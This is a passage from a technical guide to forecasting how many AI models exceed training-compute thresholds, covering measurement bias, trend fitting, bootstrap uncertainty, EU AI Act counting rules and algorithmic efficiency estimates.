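A yes-or-no count also has a bias in the other direction. There are usually many more models just below a high threshold than above it, so even if errors are equally likely to go either way, the count wrongly includes more models than it wrongly leaves out. Astronomers call the same effect Eddington bias when they count stars brighter than a given limit.

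Kumar and Manning give cumulative counts for the end of 2023 of 54 notable models above 10^23 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 4 above 10^25. So there were 35 models in the lowest of these ranges, 15 in the middle one and only 4 at the top. From 54 to 4 over two orders of magnitude, the counts fall exponentially at a rate of

b = ln(54/4) / 2 ≈ 1.3 per order of magnitude,

or by a factor of 3.7 for each tenfold increase in compute.

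To find the size of the bias, let N(x) = A·e^(−bx) be the number of models whose true log10 compute is above x. If a model's estimate is off by ε on the log scale, the estimate exceeds a threshold t when the true value exceeds t − ε. The expected number of estimates above the line is therefore the average of N(t − ε) over the possible errors:

E[N(t − ε)] = N(t) × E[e^(bε)] = N(t) × e^(b²s²/2).

The last step is the standard formula for the mean of a lognormal distribution. With b = 1.3, noise inflates the apparent count by 8% if s is 0.3 and by 36% if s is 0.6. Doubling s quadruples the exponent, so a few very uncertain estimates can inflate the count more than many moderately uncertain ones.

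The counts don't follow an exact exponential. Between 10^24 and 10^25, b is closer to 1.6, which would raise the inflation to 12% and 55%. The formula stops working close to the largest run, because the number of models drops to zero instead of tailing off. For April 2025, Kumar and Manning cite about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26, which implies a b of 2.7 and, for s = 0.6, an apparent count almost four times the true one. That is hard to believe, and two models are too few to estimate the slope reliably.

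#### Correcting the count once

For a yes-or-no count, the correction is to divide by e^(b²s²/2). For a sum of probabilities it has to be different. The estimates already contain noise, and Φ spreads each of them out again, so summing p over every model on both sides of the line inflates the count *twice*, by e^(b²s²) in total. The remedy is to move the centre of each model's distribution down before calculating its probability:

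p = Φ((log10 C − b·s² − log10 T) / s).

Smaller models outnumber larger ones, so a high estimate is more likely to come from a smaller model with an upward error than from a larger model with a downward one. The shift accounts for this by dividing an estimate by 1.3 when s is 0.3 and by 2.9 when s is 0.6.

The effect is easiest to see at 10^26 FLOP. Only two of the 25 estimates, those for Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above that threshold, but the uncorrected probabilities add up to 4.6. Most of the excess comes from the Low-precision models. GPT-4, for example, gets a 13% chance of having used at least five times its estimated compute. With the shift, the expected count is 2.0.

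At the 10^25 threshold, applying the shift to all 25 estimates would cut the expected count from 19.0 to 13.5, so it matters whether the shift is appropriate. It is appropriate for an estimate that is a raw measurement, not adjusted for how rare large models are. Estimates read off a curve of benchmark scores are close to raw measurements, and seven of the listed estimates rest on benchmark scores alone. With the error found in the cross-validation test (s = 0.36), the shift for those seven would be a factor of 1.5.

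An estimate shouldn't be shifted down if its range already describes where the true value probably lies, given everything the analyst knows. Epoch AI defines its database labels as 90% intervals, and it combines benchmark evidence with what it knows about a developer's hardware when it can. An analyst who knows that a developer didn't have the chips for a 10^26 run has already ruled out the large values, so shifting the estimate down would correct for the same thing twice. Dividing the total by e^(b²s²/2) after shifting the individual estimates would also correct twice. Figures that developers reported directly have little noise to correct.

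The right answer for Epoch AI's list is probably between the two. A reasonable compromise is to shift only the benchmark-based estimates and show the count with and without the shift.

### Unknown models, late entries and revisions

The error bars so far cover only the compute of known models. Epoch AI found its candidates by reviewing recent releases from developers with enough hardware, searching benchmark leaderboards, and checking the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, an online repository of open models. On the main leaderboards, it looked for scores at least as high as those of the weakest of three models known to be above 10^25 FLOP. This search could miss a model if its developer used 10^25 FLOP inefficiently and got mediocre results, or published no scores.

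Unreleased models are even harder to count. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) searched for models above 10^23 FLOP, partly through news searches in 15 languages besides English. They found 81, and another 86 that might have been above the threshold but lacked confirmed training details. They also noted that laboratories may keep large models secret, and that they did not know how many laboratories had done so. The list of 33 includes one unreleased model, Llama 4 Behemoth, because Meta announced it while still training it.

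Coverage also depends on how far the threshold lies below the largest training run. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 met the criteria for its Notable Models dataset, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. The gap was much smaller at 10^25 FLOP, since almost any model that large was notable at the time. By September 2026, the largest known run was Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5×10^26 FLOP, already 50 times the 10^25 threshold. As the largest runs grow, a count taken from notable models will miss more and more of the models near 10^25 FLOP.

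Models added late to a database make the count for the most recent year too low. Epoch AI says it usually adds major models within two weeks of release and others during periodic literature reviews. A small model may take years to collect the 1,000 citations that would make it notable. In the Notable Models dataset, the number of new models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI attributes most of that decline to missing data, partly because a copy of the database from a year earlier showed a decline starting even sooner. Because recent data are incomplete, Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of the data they fitted. Late entries affect a count at 10^25 less than one at 10^23, because the largest models usually attract attention at once.

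Revisions can change which models are in a count without changing the total. Kumar and Manning cite two released models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025. The mid-2025 list also has two estimates above that threshold, but one is for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May. One of April's two models must have dropped out of the count, either because its estimate fell or because Epoch AI no longer gives one.

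An analyst can account for omitted models by applying a multiplier to the count, but there is little evidence for how large it should be. Stating the multiplier separately is better than widening the error bars on compute, because omissions can only make the count too low.

### What counts as one model

Developers often release many versions of the same underlying model, so the count depends on which versions are treated as separate models. Epoch AI counts training runs in its forecast, so DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 count as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The list of 33 models also leaves out fine-tuned variants of Llama 3.1 405B.

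Closed models make this rule hard to apply. The list has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Epoch AI thinks o1 and o3 were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, the three entries represent one large training run, and the count falls from 33 to 31. The same doubt applies to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The EU uses a different rule, which depends on who does the further training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, estimated at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, a third is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer. Anything that developer builds on the same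 large pre-training run remains the same model, however much compute it adds. If OpenAI did build o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, the EU would count all three as one model too.

If a company modifies a model and can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original took, it has to use a fixed threshold for the modification. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. If the original took as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B but its developer didn't disclose the figure, the threshold would be 3.3×10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what it would be with the compute known. If developers disclosed less, more modified models could therefore count as new models under the EU's rules, even if no one changed what they trained.

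Some models above 10^25 FLOP may also fall outside the EU's class of models with systemic risk. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, but it can argue that its model lacks the capabilities the threshold is meant to indicate. If the Commission agrees, the model no longer counts. The rule also doesn't cover models offered only outside the EU, such as those offered only in China, as Kumar and Manning note. They were unsure whether image and video generators would qualify as general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines, published three months later, generally include text-to-image and text-to-video models, so Sora and the two Veo models would normally count. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

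An analyst should decide what counts as a model, based on the forecast's purpose, before calculating any probabilities. In a forecast of training runs, o1 and o3 may add nothing to the count, whereas a heavily modified model from another company may add one in a forecast of an EU office's workload.

### The newest published counts

| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 |
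| End of 2024 | 24 | 0 |
| April 2025 | about 30 | 2 |
| June 2025 | 33 | 2 with an estimate above the line |

Except for the zeros at 10^26, the figures for the first three dates come from Kumar and Manning, who took them from Epoch AI's data. The zeros follow from Epoch AI's identification of Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above that threshold. The last row comes from the list of 33. All the figures count each model as either above the threshold or not.

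The June 2025 figure of 33 still appears to be the newest published count of models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's page still showed it in late November 2026, although the wider database had grown from over 3,000 models in September 2025 to over 3,700, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. During 2024, Epoch AI saw roughly two new models above 10^25 FLOP a month. If developers had only kept up that pace for the 17 months after June 2025, there would now be about 67. That count is an extrapolation, so a forecast that starts from it should treat it as uncertain.

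Adding Grok 4 to the two models from the 2025 list gives at least three with a published estimate above 10^26. The true number of models above that threshold is probably higher, because many models released since mid-2025 come from developers that don't disclose their training compute.

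## Fitting a compute trend and projecting it forward

Analysts usually project training compute by fitting a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of each model's compute against its release date. A slope of b orders of magnitude a year means that compute grows exponentially, multiplying by 10^b each year. A slope of 0.66 therefore means growth of about 4.6 times a year, the rate Epoch AI extrapolates to 2030 in the median scenario of its May 2025 forecast.

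### The line and its two bands

Let yᵢ be the logarithm of model i's compute and tᵢ its release date in years. The fitted model is

yᵢ = a + b·tᵢ + eᵢ,

where a is the level of the line at date zero and eᵢ, the residual, is how far the model lies above or below the line. Least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. If t̄ and ȳ are the averages over n models and S = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² measures how spread out the dates are, then

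b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / S.

The residual scatter is s = √(Σeᵢ² / (n − 2)), and the standard error of the slope is s/√S. With the same scatter, doubling the span of dates halves the standard error, which would take four times as many models over the original span. Adding old models therefore makes a trend look more precise, even if compute grew at a different rate when they were trained.

At a date t₀, the confidence interval for the height of the line is

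± k·s·√(1/n + (t₀ − t̄)²/S),

and the prediction interval for one new model is

± k·s·√(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)²/S).

The multiplier k comes from the t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Both bands widen with distance from the middle of the data, because a small error in the slope shifts the line more the further it extends.

In an invented dataset, 30 models are released evenly over the six years from 2020 to 2025, training compute grows 4.6 times a year, and the residual scatter is 0.40 orders of magnitude. S, the sum of squared deviations of the release dates from their mean, is then 90, and k, the t multiplier for 90% coverage, is 1.70. The standard error of the slope is 0.042 orders of magnitude a year, which gives a 90% confidence interval for growth of 3.9 to 5.4 times a year.

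| Date | Years from the middle of the data | 90% confidence interval for the line | 90% prediction interval for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 0 | Factor of 1.3 | Factor of 4.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 3 | Factor of 1.8 | Factor of 5.3 |
| Start of 2028 | 5 | Factor of 2.4 | Factor of 6.0 |
| Start of 2030 | 7 | Factor of 3.3 | Factor of 7.2 |

Most of the prediction interval's width comes from scatter between models, which partly cancels out in a count. Every future model shares any error in the fitted line, so the line's confidence band can matter more for a count forecast than the prediction interval, even though it is narrower.

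### What noisy estimates do to the fit

Independent errors in the compute estimates don't bias the slope. They make some estimates too high and others too low at every date, which adds scatter and widens the confidence interval. Errors in the release dates would flatten the fitted line, but analysts know those dates almost exactly.

Suppose each of the 30 estimates has a log standard deviation of 0.29, which matches Epoch AI's "Confident" label. Real differences between the models then account for a scatter of only about 0.28, because 0.28² + 0.29² ≈ 0.40². A forecast of what new models will *actually* use should count the estimation error only in the fit:

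± k·√(0.28² + 0.40²·(1/n + (t₀ − t̄)²/S)).

At the start of 2028, this gives a factor of about 4 instead of 6. The factor of 6 is right for forecasting the estimate a database will list for a new model, if future estimates are as noisy as past ones.

Errors that change over time do bias the slope. If model i's log estimate is too high by δᵢ, the slope is too high by

Σ(tᵢ − t̄)δᵢ / S.

Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor raises the fitted line without changing its slope. But suppose analysts infer the compute of only the ten newest models from benchmark scores, and all ten estimates are too high by a factor of 2. The fitted growth rate then rises from 4.6x to 5.4x per year, the top of the confidence interval, and by the start of 2030 the line is too high by a factor of 3.7. Adding more models with the same bias would narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

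The bias can also make recent growth look too slow. This happens when developers train in 8-bit without announcing it, and when large recent models are left out because their developers disclose too little for an estimate.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had a similar problem with costs instead of compute in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They fitted a log-linear trend to the hardware and energy costs of 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, and found that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Google doesn't sell its TPU chips, so the researchers had to estimate what those chips cost to produce. When they excluded the models that depended on these estimates, 22 remained and the growth factor rose to about 3 a year, a statistically significant difference. The TPU estimates may be biased, or Google's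 costs may have grown more slowly, and the fit can't distinguish between the two.

### Resampling the models and redrawing their compute

A simulation can carry both the limited number of models and the errors in their estimates into the projection. Each repetition has four steps.

1. Draw a new sample of n models from the dataset with replacement, so that some models appear more than once and others not at all. Statisticians call this the *bootstrap*.
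2. Replace each model's compute with a random draw from its own distribution. Draw any shared error once, and apply it to every estimate that depends on the same assumption.
3. Refit the line.
4. Extend the new line to the forecast date, and add a random residual for each new model.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used the first three steps. They collected 123 machine-learning systems released since 1952, resampled them 1,000 times, and multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and 2. They chose this range because two methods of estimating the same model's compute had differed by about that much for a few papers. For the 98 models from 2010 to 2022, compute doubled every 5.6 months (95% interval 5.0 to 6.2), or grew 4.4 times a year (3.8 to 5.3).

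Their random factor has a log standard deviation of 0.17, well below the 0.29 of today's "Confident" records. They also describe drawing it separately for each estimate, which excludes any error the estimates share. Cottier and colleagues also simulated the error in individual cost estimates. They found an error of roughly a factor of 3 to 5 for the combined cost of hardware and energy, but report it separately from the regression's interval for the growth rate.

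As with counts, redrawing raw measurements includes their errors twice, because the bootstrap already captures them through the scatter. In the invented dataset, redrawing with a log standard deviation of 0.29 would raise the scatter from 0.40 to 0.49 and make the confidence interval for the slope 23% too wide. For independent errors, the interval is therefore modestly too cautious. Redrawing is most useful for shared errors, which the bootstrap misses because they don't add scatter. An analyst can avoid double counting by redrawing only the shared part of the error.

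#### Keeping model families together

Developers often release several sizes of a model together, as Meta did with Llama 3. Those models share a budget, a dataset and often an estimation method, so their residuals tend to have the same sign. Resampling whole families in the bootstrap, rather than individual models, avoids treating related models as independent evidence, which would make the slope look too certain.

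If models come in families of m released on the same date, and residuals within a family have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the slope grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 30 invented models were ten families of three with a correlation of 0.5, the variance would double, and the interval for annual growth would widen from 3.9–5.4 times to about 3.6–5.8 times.

#### Record-setting runs

Count forecasts often start from the largest run, but fitting the trend only to record-setting runs can bias it upward, because some models may enter that set only because their compute was overestimated. Among five models with equal true compute and a log standard deviation of 0.29, the highest estimate is on average about 2.2 times the true value, and among ten models it is about 2.8 times. A constant overestimate raises the level of the line, but if more developers compete at the frontier or estimates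 get noisier, the overestimate grows with time and makes the slope steeper too.

Overestimating one model's compute can also keep later, genuine records out of the data. Sevilla and colleagues found seven record-setting models between 2016 and 2022, and nine after they removed two very large game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. With seven records, the 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 2.3 to 19.3 months. They cautioned against fitting a regression only to record-setting models because outliers are likely to dominate the result.

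A common alternative is to fit the models that were among the ten largest when they came out. This still selects for overestimates, but less strongly, and gives more models to fit. The exact cut-off makes little difference: Epoch AI tried every one from 5 to 20 on data from 2010 to May 2024 and found compute growing by a factor of 5.15 to 5.44 a year. In a separate analysis of what drives compute growth, Epoch AI found similar slopes for the top 5, 10 and 15, and for data starting in 2017, 2018 or 2019.

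### The date a trend reaches a threshold

Setting the line equal to the logarithm of a threshold T and solving for time gives the crossing date:

t = (log10 T − a) / b.

If the largest run in September 2025 used 5×10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, then 10^28 FLOP is 20 times larger, or 1.30 orders of magnitude. At a growth rate of b orders of magnitude per year, the largest run would reach 10^28 FLOP in 1.30/b years.

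| Growth a year | Years to reach 10^28 FLOP | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 times | 1.6 | Spring 2027 |
| 4.6 times | 2.0 | September 2027 |
| 3.4 times | 2.4 | Early 2028 |

Kumar and Manning combine the two rates, 3.4 and 6.3, in their forecast. One comes from an analysis of future computing capacity and the other from the dataset's history. Both describe total compute, so applying them to the largest run assumes that its share of the total stays the same.

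If the starting estimate is wrong by a factor of 2, the crossing date shifts by log10(2)/b years, or about five months if compute grows 4.6 times a year. This shift is the same for any threshold, but an error in the growth rate shifts the date more when the threshold is further away.

Growth rates of 3.4 and 6.3 are about equally far from 4.6 on a logarithmic scale, but the slower rate delays the crossing by almost six months, while the faster one brings it forward by about four. The time to crossing is inversely proportional to the slope, so reducing the slope delays the crossing more than an equal increase brings it forward.

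A full range for the crossing date has to combine the error in the starting level with the error in the growth rate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the starting level is within a factor of 2 of the estimate and a 90% chance that growth is between 3.4 and 6.3 times a year. If the two errors are independent and normal on the log scale, the median crossing date is about 2.0 years after September 2025, and the 90% range is 1.4 to 2.7 years after, or February 2027 to May 2028.

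The skew is much larger when the growth rate is poorly known. Epoch AI fitted a trend to notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024 and found growth of 4.4 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8. Growth at the top of that interval would bring the crossing forward by about ten months from its central date, while growth at the bottom would delay it by more than five years. Any simulated trend with a zero or negative slope never crosses the threshold. An analyst should count these runs as "not by the end of the forecast" and report percentiles, since the mean may be meaningless.

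If the level and slope come from the same regression, their errors are correlated, so drawing them independently gives the wrong range of crossing dates. The procedure above avoids this if each repetition calculates the crossing date from its own refitted line.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* applied this approach to two trends. Frontier training compute grew by a factor of 4.8 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.1 to 5.6. The compute that the same kind of cluster could perform in one year grew by a factor of only 3.2 a year (2.3 to 4.3). If both trends continue, training runs have to become about 1.5 times as long each year, and a run on trend will eventually take a whole year. Epoch resampled the models many times, each time refitting both lines and recalculating the date when they meet. Calculating that date involves dividing by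 the difference between the slopes. Because the slopes' confidence intervals overlap, that difference could be close to zero, so a long tail of late dates is likely.

If training runs started at 100 days and lengthened by a factor of 1.5 each year, they would last a year after a little over three years. If developers were unwilling to train for longer than that, training compute would then grow only as fast as the clusters.

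### How much the growth rate depends on the data

Epoch AI's analysis of data to May 2024 shows how much a measured growth rate depends on the models and years included. Epoch AI bootstrapped the models to get its intervals.

| Models fitted | Period | Growth a year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4 times | 1.5 to 11.8 |
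| Top ten at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Top ten, without the two AlphaGo systems | About 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Top ten, with them | About 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 times | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 |

Some of these intervals don't overlap, even though they come from overlapping datasets. Language models started well below the frontier and caught up with it around 2020, so their growth of 9.5 times a year reflects a period of catching up that could not continue. Epoch recommended 4 to 5 times a year as a summary of the evidence and a baseline for future growth. Epoch chose this range by judgement across several fits, and it doesn't correspond to any single regression's confidence interval.

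#### Looking for a break

Epoch tested whether one straight line was enough by comparing it with a line that changes slope at some date, a line that also jumps at that date, and a curve that accelerates continuously. It compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a close fit and few parameters. For all notable models, no alternative was reliably better than the straight line. For the top ten, both lines with a break scored better than the straight line in all 1,000 bootstrap samples, with growth slowing around 2018.

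The evidence for a slowdown is therefore strong, but the growth rate after it is less certain. Depending on whether the fit allows a jump and includes the two AlphaGo systems, the recent rate is a factor of 3.3, 4.2, 4.4 or 4.8 per year. Projections from the highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of 4.4 after four years.

A break can also leave too few points on one side. When Epoch allowed the trend for notable models to change slope at any date that left at least ten models in each segment, the 90% interval for the recent growth rate ran from 3.9 to more than 100,000 times a year. In some resampled datasets, the best break came so late that the final slope was fitted to a few months of releases.

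Using only data from before GPT-3's release in 2020, Epoch found that training compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models (2.7 to 3.8) and 6.9 for frontier models (5.9 to 8.0). Projecting forward from GPT-3's 3×10^23 FLOP at those rates gives a largest training run of about 1.8×10^25 or 2.7×10^26 FLOP by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra is 5×10^25 FLOP, which lies between the two projections but outside the range implied by either growth rate's confidence interval. An analyst in 2020 who relied on either dataset's interval would therefore have projected too little compute or too much.

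The same thing had happened before. Sevilla and colleagues recount that Amodei and Hernandez studied 15 systems from 2012 to 2018 and found a doubling time of 3.4 months, or about 11-fold growth a year. Lyzhov added seven later models and found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020.

### Evidence since 2025

OpenAI's GPT-5 appears to be the clearest counterexample to steady growth in training compute. Epoch AI concluded that it probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Earlier GPT generations had each been roughly 100 times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that continuing that pattern would take 10^27 FLOP of pre-training compute. Epoch had already warned that the trend in OpenAI's flagship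 models was extremely noisy. The estimate from five models was growth by a factor of 10.9 a year, with a 90% interval of 4.0 to 62.6.

Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5, including experiments, than GPT-4.5, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to scale post-training productively. GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that a developer can have more compute and still put less of it into its next model, but only weak evidence that compute has stopped growing.

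A slowdown takes time to appear in a trend fitted to the largest training runs, because the record can't fall and models below it don't enter the data. Plotting each developer's successive flagship models as well can help analysts detect a slowdown.

The published trend hasn't changed much. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. But most of the data in a fit that starts in 2020 comes from before 2026, and Grok 4 was still the largest known run in September 2026. At 4.6 times a year from the assumed starting point, the largest run should have reached 2.3×10^27 FLOP by then. Either no developer completed a run that large, or one did without publishing enough for an estimate. The second seems more likely because the leading developers disclose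 so little, but the public data isn't enough to confirm this.

A training run could plausibly cross 10^28 FLOP in late 2027 or early 2028, as far as hardware is concerned, if a developer devotes most of a site like Meta's planned Hyperion data centre to it. Epoch puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. With 16-bit numbers and 35% utilisation, it could perform about 4.5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch expects Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which could perform 1.1×10^28 FLOP in the same time.

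Chip supply is the main reason to expect slower growth later. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. Its *Data Insights* reported on 18 November 2026 that total compute capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If the compute used by the largest run grows by a factor of 5 a year while capacity grows by 2.5, that run's share of capacity must double each year unless runs also get longer. Starting from 3% of the world's capacity, the largest run would need all of it after about five years.

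Epoch AI makes a similar point about whole companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch expected this to continue in 2026. Once their share is large, their compute growth will depend more directly on how fast the industry can produce chips.

### Putting the choice of trend into the forecast

Over four years, growth of 3.4 times a year multiplies compute by 134, and growth of 6.3 times a year multiplies it by 1,575, a twelvefold difference. The ends of Epoch's confidence interval, 4 and 6 times a year, differ by only a factor of 5 over the same period. The choice of source can therefore matter more than the statistical error within one source.

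A simulation can include that choice by picking a source or window at random in each repetition, then drawing a slope from it. The variance of the slope is then the average variance within the sources plus the variance between their central rates. If growth rates of 3.4 and 6.3 times a year are equally likely, and each has the same relative error as Epoch's 5 times a year, the difference between them accounts for about 86% of the variance, so collecting more models to narrow either estimate would do little to reduce it.

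The weights are a judgement. The mixture has two peaks, and its median falls between them, where the probability from either source is low. Showing the result for each source alongside the mixture is clearer.

None of these intervals includes the chance that growth changes after the data end. An analyst can include it by sampling a date for the change and a new growth rate. Suppose the compute of the largest run grows 4.6 times in the first year after September 2025 and then 2.5 times a year, the growth rate of chip supply. The largest run then reaches 10^28 FLOP after 2.6 years instead of 2.0. After four years, it is 72 times its starting size instead of 448 times. A possible slowdown therefore matters less for when the first model crosses a nearby threshold than for how large the largest run will be by the end of the decade.

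## Adding an efficiency trend when the threshold stands for a capability

As algorithms and training data improve, models trained with the same amount of compute become more capable. A count of models above 10^25 FLOP therefore misses a growing number that are as capable as the first models above that threshold but needed less compute. An analyst who cares about capability can instead forecast how many models will match the capability of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in a reference year, such as 2023.

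### A threshold that falls every year

If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that took T₀ in the reference year takes

T(t) = T₀ / g^t

after t years. The analyst can also leave the threshold where it is and scale up the models. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since the reference date, or C × g^t. A model's compute exceeds T(t) exactly when its effective compute exceeds T₀.

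An analyst has to compare each model with the threshold at that model's release date. A model trained with 5×10^23 FLOP in 2026 would be more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2023, but later efficiency gains don't improve the older model. Applying the 2026 threshold to every model in a database would wrongly count the 2023 model.

The factor g describes average progress, but developers differ in efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 performed similarly and came out about a month apart, but GPT-5 took about a fifth of the training compute. At g = 3, a factor of 5 equals about 18 months of average progress. A simulation should therefore draw a separate efficiency for each model. This scatter raises the expected count, as measurement noise does, but the extra models really have the capability, so the analyst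 shouldn't correct for them.

### How researchers estimate the trend

The usual method is to fit performance to compute, data and date together, then read off how much compute a later date saves.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of performance was loss on standard texts, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates loss to a model's size and data, and let efficiency grow with time:

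L = E + A / (N·e^(μt))^α + B / (D·e^(νt))^β.

N and D are again the model's parameters and training tokens, and t is the release date. E is the loss that no model can get below, and A, B, α and β are constants. Better algorithms increase the effective number of parameters at the rate μ and the effective number of tokens at the rate ν. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate μ + ν for a fixed N and D, so g = e^(μ+ν).

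In the researchers' preferred version of the equation, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3. Epoch AI's count forecast cites a range of 1.8 to 5.3, which matches the interval after rounding it to 5 to 14 months. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation. Pooling the ten that best predicted held-out models barely changed the median but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or 1.6 to 256 times a year, so a large part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of equation.

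This estimate covers pre-training only, and the data stop in 2023. The *Rosetta Stone* paper uses newer models and a broader measure of performance. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then assumed that

score = k × ln C + q,

where k is the gain in score from more compute and q is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family has four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, so q should be about the same within a family. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models that were not distilled from others, q then rose by 0.297 a year, which gives g = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

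Their range for g is 1 to 50, mostly because estimates of k differ between the model families. Llama 3.1 alone gives a g of 20x a year, while the two older families give 4x and 5x. A smaller k raises g because less of the improvement is then attributed to compute and more to q, and because each unit of q is equivalent to more compute.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, instead measured how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls once one model has reached it. For each level of a benchmark index, the team fitted a line through the successive records for least training compute among models from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a factor of 57 using a weighted mean, which is rounded to 60 in the title.

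The individual rates range from 2 to 30,000 times a year, and some of the lines have only two or three points. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both widely thought to have used compute inefficiently, were largely responsible for the result. Without them, the mean fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter also noted that later models may be better tuned to benchmarks, and that reasoning models use some of their compute when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. According to MIRI, the author expected a rate of 20 times for the next year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

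Catch-up is in principle the right quantity for counting models that match a *past* capability. Later developers know that the goal is reachable, and they can train on the outputs of models that already reached it. But lines through record-low compute follow the most efficient developer at each date. If an analyst uses such a line as T(t) for every developer, the count will include models from developers who were much less efficient.

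### Newer estimates

Work since then hasn't narrowed the range. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author's best guess, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three figures for algorithmic progress that agree on a gain of 3 to 4 times a year. They come from the eight-month halving time, a guess by Anthropic head Dario Amodei, and falling prices for open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Because the last two are a guess and a price trend, their agreement with the first is only weak evidence of how fast training efficiency improves.

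### What the range does to the threshold

The table applies each rate for three years to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Source | What the rate measures | Rate a year | Matching compute after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute for a given loss | 3 (1.8 to 5.3) | 3.7×10^23 (6.7×10^22 to 1.7×10^24) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given capability score | 6 (1 to 50) | 4.6×10^22 (8×10^19 to 10^25) |
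| Epoch AI, best guess | All training compute, including post-training | 10 (2 to 50) | 10^22 (8×10^19 to 1.3×10^24) |
| MIRI, expectation | Least compute that repeats a capability | 20 (2 to 200) | 1.3×10^21 (1.3×10^18 to 1.3×10^24) |

The ranges differ in coverage. The first is a 95% interval and the last two are 80% intervals. The second, 1 to 50, covers the intervals from all three Llama families and spreads the threshold over five orders of magnitude. MIRI's two measured rates, 16× and 60× a year, would put the threshold at 2.4×10^21 and 4.6×10^19 FLOP.

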